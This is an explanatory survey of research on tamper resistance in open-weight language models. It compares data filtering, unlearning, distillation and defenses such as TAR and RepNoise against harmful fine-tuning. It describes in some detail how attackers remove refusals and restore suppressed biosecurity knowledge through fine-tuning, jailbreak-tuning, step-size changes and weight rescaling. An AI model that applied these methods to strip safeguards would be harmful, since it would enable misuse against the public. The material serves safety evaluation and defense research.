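O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. In an earlier benchmark, circuit breaking was the most tamper-resistant method available. The filtered models resisted the 10,000-step attack, and the researchers reported that filtering outperformed circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten. They didn't test TAR because they considered it too expensive and delicate.

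Filtering also withstood harmless fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't change the filtered models' biosecurity scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Filtering did worse against an attack that changes a model's internal activity directly instead of its weights. This attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions, though not in the harder format.

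The long attack cost only roughly $170, for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors at $5 per processor-hour. It used less than 0.1 percent as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more.

The team expects the data to be the greater obstacle. The benchmark and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material might take even more expertise. This is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but less convincing for published papers, which an attacker could collect much as the developer did when building the filter. The team leaves open how much effort a successful dataset would take.

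Filtering has also given some protection in models trained on biological sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), models trained without viral proteins did worse on tasks involving viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models took more computation to restore, but one attack run that changed all the weights cost only about $50.

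Developers may be able to make relearning harder by suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out of the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of biomedical papers as after filtering alone to bring a model with a billion weights up to the unfiltered model's level on such papers. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, although this trade-off improved with model size.

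### Where filtering helps less

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this by impairing a filtered model's ability to retrieve information related to biological threats from the prompt. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

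How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. They wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test mainly shows that filtered models can find answers in text they are given. It doesn't show whether they could explain a difficult paper or combine several into a plan, which would help an attacker more.

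Filtering also does little about behavior that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models with 1.7 billion weights each, one of them trained by other researchers on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can learn from almost any text.

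Hacking ability falls somewhere between the two, because it combines specialized knowledge with ordinary programming skill. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

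The filtered model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3. Moonshot wanted to preserve general programming ability, which is probably much of what it takes to exploit a flaw. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company filtered both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. However, Maier concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, anything K3 learned about hacking in its original pretraining may still be in the weights. The scores also describe the model before anyone has fine-tuned it, so they don't measure tamper resistance.

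### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Developers who don't want to retrain a model from scratch can use unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of a subject with little compute, but a short fine-tuning run usually restores that knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this happens because existing methods are imperfect or because changing a model's outputs is the wrong goal.

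Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text only. They treated Korean as the ability to remove, and fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. Judged by outputs alone, this is about as good as unlearning can get. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it.

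A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same oracle, then picked up Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. All three models had behaved almost identically before the attack, so the difference must have been in their weights. The bilingual model had stopped showing its Korean but had kept much of the underlying ability. The same pattern appeared when researchers removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

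Distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Since the student learns only from those outputs, it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that they don't reveal. An oracle isn't available in practice, so Lee, Foote and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then distilled it into a student that started with random weights. The students relearned the removed ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle.

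The quality of the unlearning still matters. The best arithmetic teacher solved 80 percent of the addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3 percent of the multiplication and division problems. The worst teacher solved 62 percent and 6.8 percent respectively, and its student was less resistant.

Distilling into random weights means training a whole new model, so the team developed a method with an adjustable cost. Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO) first suppresses the unwanted ability, which gives weights θ. It then damages a copy of the model by replacing θ with

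(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N,

where N is a set of random weights, β sets the amount of noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard. Finally, the damaged copy learns from the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95 percent of its performance on the abilities to keep. With a larger α, less of the hidden knowledge survives, but the repair takes longer.

To measure this trade-off, Lee, Foote and colleagues scored robustness on a scale where 0 is the result of unlearning alone and 1 is the result of training a new model on perfectly filtered data. Robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on repair in the language experiment, and faster at first in the arithmetic experiment. At its strongest, UNDO matched the model trained on filtered data with 60 to 80 percent as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining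 data, whereas a filter has to sort all of it.

UNDO's saving applies only to developers who have already trained the original model. A developer starting from nothing must train a full model and then use another 60 to 80 percent of the training compute to repair it, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter adds less than 1 percent. UNDO makes more sense for a developer who planned to distill the model anyway.

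The match with filtering also comes from small models, attacks of at most 500 steps, and abilities that are easy to separate, such as Korean and English. Dangerous biology is harder to separate because it overlaps with ordinary biology. In a more realistic test, the team used UNDO to remove knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, fell by nearly 5 percent. Other defenses had a similar tradeoff between resistance and performance. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

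### Zero information and one training step

Filtering and distillation both seem to work by reducing the amount of harmful information in the model. In the October paper, Rosati and colleagues asked whether a developer could use this reduction to obtain a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the number of steps an attack needs.

Information here means mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. For filtering, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between a harmful dataset and the finished weights. This is zero if the dataset is an independent sample and the developer excludes all of it. For unlearning, it is the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions. If this is zero, no method of predicting the answers from the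 representation can do better than guessing from the overall frequency of each answer.

Their counterexample has zero information in both senses and still takes only one step to attack. Suppose each input x is −1 or +1, and the correct answer is x. The model's output is a·x, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. For every input, the attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model then answers correctly on every input.

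The model can also have a second weight, which the developer trains only on safe data for a useful task. The harmful data then has no influence on the released model, and the attack doesn't affect the useful task. Therefore, any certificate that depends only on mutual information and covers this model can guarantee at most one step when that information is zero.

A small change to the model shows that zero information is also compatible with an attack that never succeeds. Let the output be a·b·x. If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, one step of size 1 again solves the task. If both weights are 0, the slope is zero for both and gradient descent never moves. The two versions give the same outputs and contain the same information about the answers, but one has a hitting time of 1 and the other an infinite one. (An attacker could get past the second by setting b to 1 by hand,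 which doesn't change the outputs.)

The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a particular language model would learn virology. The toy model learns so fast because its input already contains the answer, and the attacker only has to connect it to the output. The chemistry and ordinary biology left in a language model's filtered training data might similarly make virology easy to learn. Filtering can't remove everything that helps, so the only way to know how much the remaining knowledge helps is to measure it.

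Rosati and colleagues give some evidence on this from BERT-tiny, the small text classifier that Henderson and colleagues also used. They trained it to tell world news from business news, then removed that ability by training its internal activity on these articles to resemble its activity on sports and science articles. Accuracy fell from 91.7 to 53.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then counted the fine-tuning steps each of three models needed to reach 75 percent accuracy with a low loss.

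The scrubbed model needed 252 steps on average, and a model with random weights had not reached the same point after 1,000. But an ordinary pretrained BERT-tiny that had never received the news training needed only 75. General pretraining had evidently provided most of what the task required, so the lack of training on the task gave little protection. The scrubbed model was slower even though it had once been trained on the task, so the scrubbing must have done something other than return it to its state before that training.

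The comparison is a limited test of filtering. The 75-step model had no training on this task, but its original pretraining text may well have included business and world news. It was also much worse than the scrubbed model at sorting sports from science articles (34 percent accuracy against 96 percent), so the two models would not have been equally useful to a developer. And sorting news is much easier to learn than expert biology.

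The order of training can also matter. Rosati and colleagues continued training a model with 160 million weights, inserting a fixed amount of training on a target task at different points. The model tended to recover the task faster when that training came later. Every version had trained on the same target data, so knowing a model's training data isn't enough to predict how long an attack will take.

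### The fastest equivalent model

One way to reparameterize a language model is to rescale its query and key weights, two sets of weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Only the product of the two affects the model's outputs, so multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves the outputs the same.

Training speed does change, because the stored key weights are now an eighth of their former size and the gradient for each is eight times as large. Under plain gradient descent, a training step therefore has 64 times as much effect on the keys and a sixty-fourth as much on the queries. This can speed up or slow down the attack, depending on which weights it has to change. With Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, the factor would be about 8 instead of 64.

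Mutual information doesn't change under rescaling either, so a certificate based on it can't exceed the hitting time of the rescaled version that is fastest to attack. This ceiling might still be useful if even that version is slow to attack, but it can be far below the number of steps measured on the original weights. The scrubbed BERT-tiny, for example, recovered in 25 steps instead of 280 after reparameterization with a rescaling factor of 32.

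A related experiment shows that the number of steps an attack takes can be a poor measure of tamper resistance. Rosati and colleagues attached a new output layer to a frozen language model and set it up so that the released version revealed nothing about the news categories it was meant to learn. They then shrank the features feeding into that layer, which did not change the released outputs. With full-size features, the attack typically succeeded at the first step. At 2 percent of full size, it took about 306 steps, and at 1.5 percent it failed to finish in 500. But an attacker can remove the entire delay by raising the step size to compensate.

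### A second attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues then applied rescaling to two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,173 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions in the benchmark and kept the other 100 for testing. Each attack was a single pass of 293 steps with plain gradient descent, repeated three times with the questions in different orders. The last column gives the median number of steps before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60 percent.

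| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on test questions (%) | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model ended about 10 points behind on the training questions and 15 behind on the test questions. Rescaling removed the first gap and cut the second to 6 points. It required one pass over the query and key weights, with no extra data or training. Rosati and colleagues conclude from these results that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once rescaling is taken into account, though elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this number of steps.

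The last row of the table shows the unfiltered model after rescaling. This model had seen all the harmful text, yet it was slower to attack than the filtered model and scored slightly lower on the test questions. It took at least 225 steps to reach 60 percent in all three runs, while the filtered model in its original form took at most 175. So being slow to attack in one parameterization doesn't show that a model lacks the harmful knowledge.

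But this doesn't mean the filtered model had the knowledge all along. The two models had the same design and the same amount of training, so the difference in their data probably caused the original gap, even if the scale of the weights played a part. The evidence that rescaling closes the gap is also weaker on the test questions, which measure knowledge better than questions the model has just trained on. The remaining gap is 6 points, or six questions out of 100, and the filtered model's score varied by about 5 points between runs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that gap is real.

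The comparison may also make filtering look less protective than it is. An attacker could rescale either model, so an evaluator should compare the fastest version of each. Rosati and colleagues tested the unfiltered model only as released and in a version meant to be slower. Some other rescaling might speed it up as much as multiplying by 8 sped up the filtered model, which would restore the gap between them.

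The two teams' attacks also tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained on research papers for 10,000 steps and checked whether the model had learned the facts in them. Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself, for about 3 percent as many steps. These included the 405 questions with shortcuts, which other models could answer from the answer choices alone, so some of the improvement may come from learning how the test's answers are written. General practice with the multiple-choice format is a less likely explanation, because when O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with the weak filter on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice documents, its score on the questions without shortcuts rose by only 2 points.

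The two teams disagree less about what filtering can guarantee than their dispute suggests. O'Brien and colleagues presented test results rather than a guarantee, and warned in 2025 that other attacks might recover more than theirs had. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack, but object to treating the absence of information from a model as proof that they do.

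Running the 10,000-step attack on both models, after searching for the fastest rescaling of each, could settle whether filtering slows a well-prepared attacker. The same check would be useful for the finding that UNDO matches filtered training and for the factor of 20 that Glarou and Jaggi found, since an attacker who can easily rescale a model will start from whichever version trains fastest.

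## Independent tests and benchmarks of tamper resistance

Papers that introduce a tamper-resistant model often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps. In tests by other researchers, the best defenses have lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. These researchers mostly repeated the original attacks a few times, changed ordinary training settings or trained for longer, and rarely needed a new kind of attack.

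### Repeating the developers' own attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two defenses, TAR and RepNoise. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks, and RepNoise pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text toward random noise. They downloaded the developers' released models and used only the kinds of attack that each team had said its defense could resist. RepNoise's developers had reported that their version of Llama 2 still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

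The original RepNoise test always gave the attacker the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the developers' code and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the step sizes tested, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack.

They also repeated three of TAR's original 1,000-step attacks five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45 percent. In the repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60 percent accuracy, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures all fell within the range of the repeats, so they were valid measurements of runs that happened to go badly for the attacker.

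An unlucky attacker needs more runs. Five runs of 1,000 steps add up to 5,000 steps, but a factor of five is small compared with the difference in scale between an attack and the original training.

When Qi and colleagues replaced each team's custom training code with a standard Hugging Face program, the attacks on both defenses became more reliable, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. They then changed one of the TAR attacks so that the step size rose more gradually at the start and shrank toward the end. This version consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy.

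They chose that change after looking at how TAR resisted the original attack. In the first few steps, the gradients on the TAR model were extremely large and the attacker's loss rose sharply, probably because the oversized updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. With a gentler start, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. Tamirisa and colleagues had changed TAR's training objective partly because of a similar early spike, but the finished model still produced one in these attacks. Much of TAR's resistance may therefore have come from unstable training in the first few steps, which an attacker can avoid with common techniques.

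Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored most of the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its biosecurity accuracy after training on the text that its developers had used to preserve its harmless abilities. Neither dataset was supposed to contain the missing material, so the models must have kept much of what their developers described as removed or unlearned. An attack with hazardous data would not show this, because it might teach a model the subject again from scratch.

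**Prompt format.** The first public version of TAR scored about 25 percent on the biosecurity questions, the same as guessing. That test compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person find the answer in the model's full reply. Accuracy rose above 45 percent without any fine-tuning.

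Tamirisa and colleagues released a second version that didn't have this weakness. They had found that the text meant to preserve harmless abilities in the first version included a lot of biology, and they removed the biology. But the second version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

The damage went beyond biology, and multiple-choice scores alone would not have shown most of it. The second version's MMLU score was about 11 points below the undefended model's, close to the loss that Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. But its score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent on school mathematics problems and from 54.7 to 21.1 percent on a programming test. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, with a rise from 4.3 to 18.8 percent on one test.

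Qi and colleagues recommend that developers say exactly which changes to a model their defense is meant to withstand. They compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover a burglar with explosives. For defenses meant to stop more than accidental damage, they advise testing with attacks designed against the specific defense, repeating runs with different seeds, and using several measures of both safety and usefulness.

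### Changing the step size

In the February 2026 paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues attacked ten earlier defenses at up to five step sizes, the largest 30 times the smallest. An attack counted as successful if the model's biosecurity accuracy passed 60 percent, and no attack ran for more than 510 steps. The table gives averages over three runs. GradDiff and the three NPO methods make hazardous text less probable, while RMU, like RepNoise, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes such text.

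| Defense | Accuracy before attack (%) | Steps to 60% at the smallest step size | Steps to 60% at the fastest step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48 | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26 | not reached | 23 |
| Representation rerouting | 25 | about 300, not all runs | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33 | not reached | 30 |
| SimNPO | 34 | not reached | 30 |
| NPO | 28 | not reached | 40 |
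| NPO-SAM | 28 | not reached | 43 |
| GradDiff | 23 | not reached | 50 |
| TAR | 29 | not reached | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 41 | not tested | 126 |

TAR was not the only defense that looked strong at the smallest step size. Seven defenses lasted all 510 steps at that size, but only 23 to 66 steps at a size that worked better for the attacker. None of the attacks on the earlier defenses doubled the model's perplexity, so by that measure the attacker ended up with a working model. The result for RepNoise is especially credible because Rosati was the first author of the paper that introduced RepNoise.

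TAR lasted more than six times as long as the undefended model, although the undefended model started much closer to the target. The undefended model's starting score of 48 percent is well below the 65 percent that O'Brien and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests the two teams scored the questions differently. Step counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

The last row is the *Deep Ignorance* model with the strong filter, which had withstood a 10,000-step attack in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests. Rosati and colleagues raised its score to 62 percent in about 126 steps. But the unfiltered version scored only 43 percent in the original tests, before any attack, so Rosati and colleagues' attack did more than restore what the filter withheld. It may have taught the model additional biology, or how to answer this kind of question. The result shows that a short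 attack can give a filtered model a high score on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that filtering delayed the recovery of the withheld knowledge by only 126 steps.

### Why an average overstates resistance

Suppose an attack a removes a safeguard at cost c(a). Let F be all the attacks that a resistance claim covers, and let T be the ones someone has tested. Since every attack in T is also in F,

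lowest c(a) in F ≤ lowest c(a) in T ≤ average c(a) in T.

The quantity on the left is the true resistance, and a valid resistance bound B can't exceed it. Testing gives the other two quantities, which are at least as high as the true resistance. An average can therefore support an upper bound on the cost of removing a safeguard, but not a lower bound.

In the sweep, attacks on TAR took more than 510 steps at one step size and 126, 76, 66 and 66 at the other four. The average is at least 169 steps, but the fastest attacks needed only 66, and an untried attack might need fewer.

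The same problem affects averages of scores after an attack. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks on biosecurity knowledge. Both the TAR team and Qi's team had found that attacks using LoRA largely broke the defense, but only 2 of the 28 used it, so the average gave little weight to the attacks that worked.

That average isn't a good guide to a typical attack either. Twenty of the 28 attacks used the same method and dataset with different settings, so the average mostly reflects one kind of attack. Estimating what a typical attacker would achieve requires a sample of the attacks that people actually use, and nobody has such a sample.

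### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attacker's method fixed and followed each attack for much longer than most developers had. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning) to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers in three separate attacks, each with a different step size and three passes through the data. In total, they ran 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones for comparison.

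At 21 points during each attack, the researchers measured the model's harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and its accuracy on 600 general questions. They plotted both against the amount of training, which they call a cost curve. The curve shows when the safeguard fails and whether the model is still useful by then, so there is no need to choose a stopping point.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 attacks on defended models, by an average of 0.372. That count includes rises as small as 0.022, so the variation between models matters more than the fact that harmfulness always rose.

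On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the defenses made almost no difference. The six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model reached 0.528. On Llama 2 at the same step size, the model defended with Vaccine rose in both harmfulness, from 0.013 to 0.393, and general accuracy, from 45 to 54 percent. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

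VAA did much better on one model. This defense trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, with extra attention to the kinds of request where its refusals are weakest. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any step size. But VAA had already lowered the model's general accuracy from 66.4 to 42.5 percent before the attack, and the attack at the largest step size reduced it further to 37.8 percent. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness reached 0.363 before falling to 0.241, and general accuracy dropped from 45.5 to 25.5 percent, so some of the attacked models would be of little use.

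Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with one random seed and one dataset. Given how much results varied between seeds in the tests of TAR and RepNoise, the exact figures could easily change. This matters more for the defenses that held than for those that failed, because one successful run is enough to show that an attack can work. VAA's result on Zephyr, for example, might not hold with another seed, different data or a longer attack. The team also had to adapt SAM-unlearning from biology to general harmful requests, which its developers had not designed it for.

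Zloczower and colleagues connect their results to advice that Carlini and colleagues gave in 2019 about attacks on image classifiers. Carlini's group argued that an attacker who can run 100 steps can, in most realistic situations, also run 1,000, so a tester should double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't get stronger. Hardly any of the defenses that Zloczower's group tested would pass that check.

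### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench*, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, searches automatically for attack settings instead of using a fixed list. It includes nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data to simulate accidental damage, and six fine-tune it on harmful data in various forms. The ninth alters the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Each attack on a model gets 40 trials, and a program chooses the settings for each trial based on earlier results. After the last trial, it keeps the most harmful result within the 10 percent limit on lost general ability.

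With 21 models, this comes to 7,560 trial attacks. The models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights and include five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which developers had added defenses. Hossain and colleagues rank models by their worst result over all nine attacks. The harmfulness score again runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

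Every model's worst result was above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests written in the style of a jailbreak prompt. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, with an average score of 0.82 compared with 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning.

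TAR was the only defended version of Llama whose worst harmfulness score was clearly lower than the undefended model's, at about 0.76 compared with 0.88. However, it scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 45 percent. Some of that loss came from not following the required answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers. TAR would rank first on harmfulness alone, but its reduced ability probably explains part of that result.

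A similar effect complicates comparisons of ordinary models. After an attack, the Qwen3 models with full safety and instruction training were generally less harmful than the versions without it, but the opposite was true for Llama 3. Hossain and colleagues examined the answers and found that both kinds of Llama model refused about equally often after an attack, but the instruction-trained ones wrote better harmful answers. The score depends on both how often a model complies and how well it answers, so a model can rank as more resistant only because it is worse at answering questions.

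The team also built its own defended models by applying seven methods to each of three models, with the settings recommended in the original papers. Booster, SDD and two other methods left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to below 10 percent, and average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

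Several of these defenses had been designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2 percent of the training data was harmful. They adjusted two defenses to resist it and then searched again for the attacker's best settings. Booster now reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full attack, every adjusted defense still ended with a score of 0.82 or higher. Booster might therefore help a company whose customer data contains a few harmful examples, but it would barely slow someone trying to remove the safeguard.

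In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no harder to attack. An attack using 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a harmfulness of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

*TamperBench* reports the strongest result its search found, which is more useful than an average, but 40 trials can miss a better combination. Its main experiments cover only refusal, so they don't test filtered training data. Another benchmark, *TamperTest*, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into one number, the tamper resistance integral. This makes models easier to compare, but an integral adds up results over a whole run, so it can hide when the model first becomes dangerous.

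Users can also bypass some safeguards without fine-tuning the model, so *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* treats resistance to fine-tuning as an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

### What tampering reveals about worst-case behavior

A company that tests a model with thousands of prompts learns the worst behavior those prompts produced. Other prompts might produce something worse, but there are too many to try them all. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether tampering could give a more cautious estimate of a model's worst behavior. They compared this to testing a building under loads several times greater than it will carry.

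They used eight methods to suppress biosecurity knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved each model at eight stages of training. A TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released brought the total to 65 models. They tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on each. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows biosecurity accuracy and conversation test scores for the best version of some of these models.

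| Method | Accuracy before attack (%) | After the best prompt attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) | Conversation score before attack (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting looks nearly perfect in the prompt tests, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored almost all of the model's knowledge of the subject. A developer who ran only the prompt tests would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. That is too little training to teach the model much biology, so the knowledge was probably never removed.

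TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its accuracy by more than 10 points. This is compatible with the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, because Che and colleagues stopped at 16 steps and TAR lasted at least 66 in the sweep. But Che and colleagues gave the resistance little weight because their TAR models often couldn't write fluent text.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, as a stand-in for unforeseen methods. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A fine-tuning test therefore estimates fairly well what future prompts might extract, even for a company that never releases its weights. The estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because the Institute's attack did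 better on five models and all 65 were versions of the same Llama model.

The results of different attacks were also related. In a statistical analysis, three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on different models. If this holds for other models, testers could learn most of what a long list of attacks would show from a few very different ones. But the malicious fine-tuning attacks differed from the rest, so a test without them would miss the most important results.

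For open-weight models, a tampering test measures the threat directly, but developers haven't always run one before release. Che and colleagues point out that Meta didn't mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker could remove the safeguards and measured how dangerous the models would then be. Their hypothetical attacker was skilled and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train an equally capable model from scratch. By comparison, the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $170.

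The team trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The paper doesn't report how few training steps would be enough, so it gives no estimate of the cost of removing the safeguard.

The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own training methods. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. The released model had scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused them all. The fine-tuned model did better than human experts on these questions, but still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

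Training on 264 hacking challenges had little effect. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither the original model nor the trained one could complete the more realistic network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there was no safeguard to remove. Most of its failures came from poor planning and misuse of tools.

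OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended on comparisons with other models. In biology, the fine-tuned model was slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's own tests and worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means meaningful help for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model was usually a little better than the leading open-weight models of the time, but on most tests some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release would add only a little risk, and reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing.

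The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because the researchers didn't fine-tune those models for harm and so probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. But their own attack may have been weaker than a real one could be. They list small training sets and simple tools among its limits, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

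OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. Halving the data evidently had little effect, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which deleted everything it flagged, had a clear effect before fine-tuning.

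Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on comparisons with existing open models. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the risk could become high over a series of releases without any single one appearing to matter. Their conclusion about gpt-oss also depends on the models and training methods available in mid-2025, and attackers will still have access to the weights when better ones exist.

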